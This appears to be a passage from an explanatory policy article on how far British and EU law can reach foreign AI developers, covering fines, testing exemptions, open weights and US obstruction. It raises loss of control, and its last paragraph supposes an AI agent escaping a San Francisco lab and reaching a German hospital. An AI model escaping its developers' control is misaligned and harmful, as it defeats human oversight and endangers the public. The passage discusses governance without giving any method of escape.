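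| Who has the task of dealing with loss of control | UK AISI studies it | The AI Office, for models on the European market | No named body |

### Legal power without the laboratories

Britain and the EU must deal with companies whose most valuable models and computers are mostly elsewhere. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that developers in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, make most of the leading models. But the developer Mistral is French, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could apply to its staff and offices there even though its parent company is American.

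Access to the European market gives the Commission a good deal of influence over AI developers. Suppose a developer earns €20 billion worldwide, €4 billion of it in the EU. If the Commission demands test results or an incident report, complying costs very little and refusing could bring a €600 million fine, so the developer will almost certainly send the documents. European officials have a legal right to information about American models that most American officials can only request.

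They might not have a right to all of it. Virkkunen has said the Act covers a model's whole life, but the Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that an unreleased model in a closed test, such as the one in July 2026, was exempt. The Commission could reply that OpenAI already sold related models in Europe. No court has decided the question.

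Market access gives the Commission less leverage if it wants a developer to abandon a product. The company in the example might give up some of its €4 billion in European sales to protect the other €16 billion. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer a new model in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. If a developer withheld a dangerous model from the EU in the same way, Europeans could not buy it, but criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack European hospitals.

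Open weights weaken the power further, because a Chinese company that obeyed a recall order could take down its own download page but not the copies people already had.

An American president can also obstruct foreign oversight, as the British testers found in September. If the US government forbade a developer to show a model to foreigners, the Commission could fine the developer for obeying. It might hesitate, since European governments depend on the United States for defense and much of their computing.

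European law is weakest before a model is released. The Commission can ask how a developer secures its laboratory, but it can't send inspectors into a building in San Francisco unless the company consents or American authorities help. An AI agent that escapes from that building can reach a German hospital even if its developer never offered the model in Germany.
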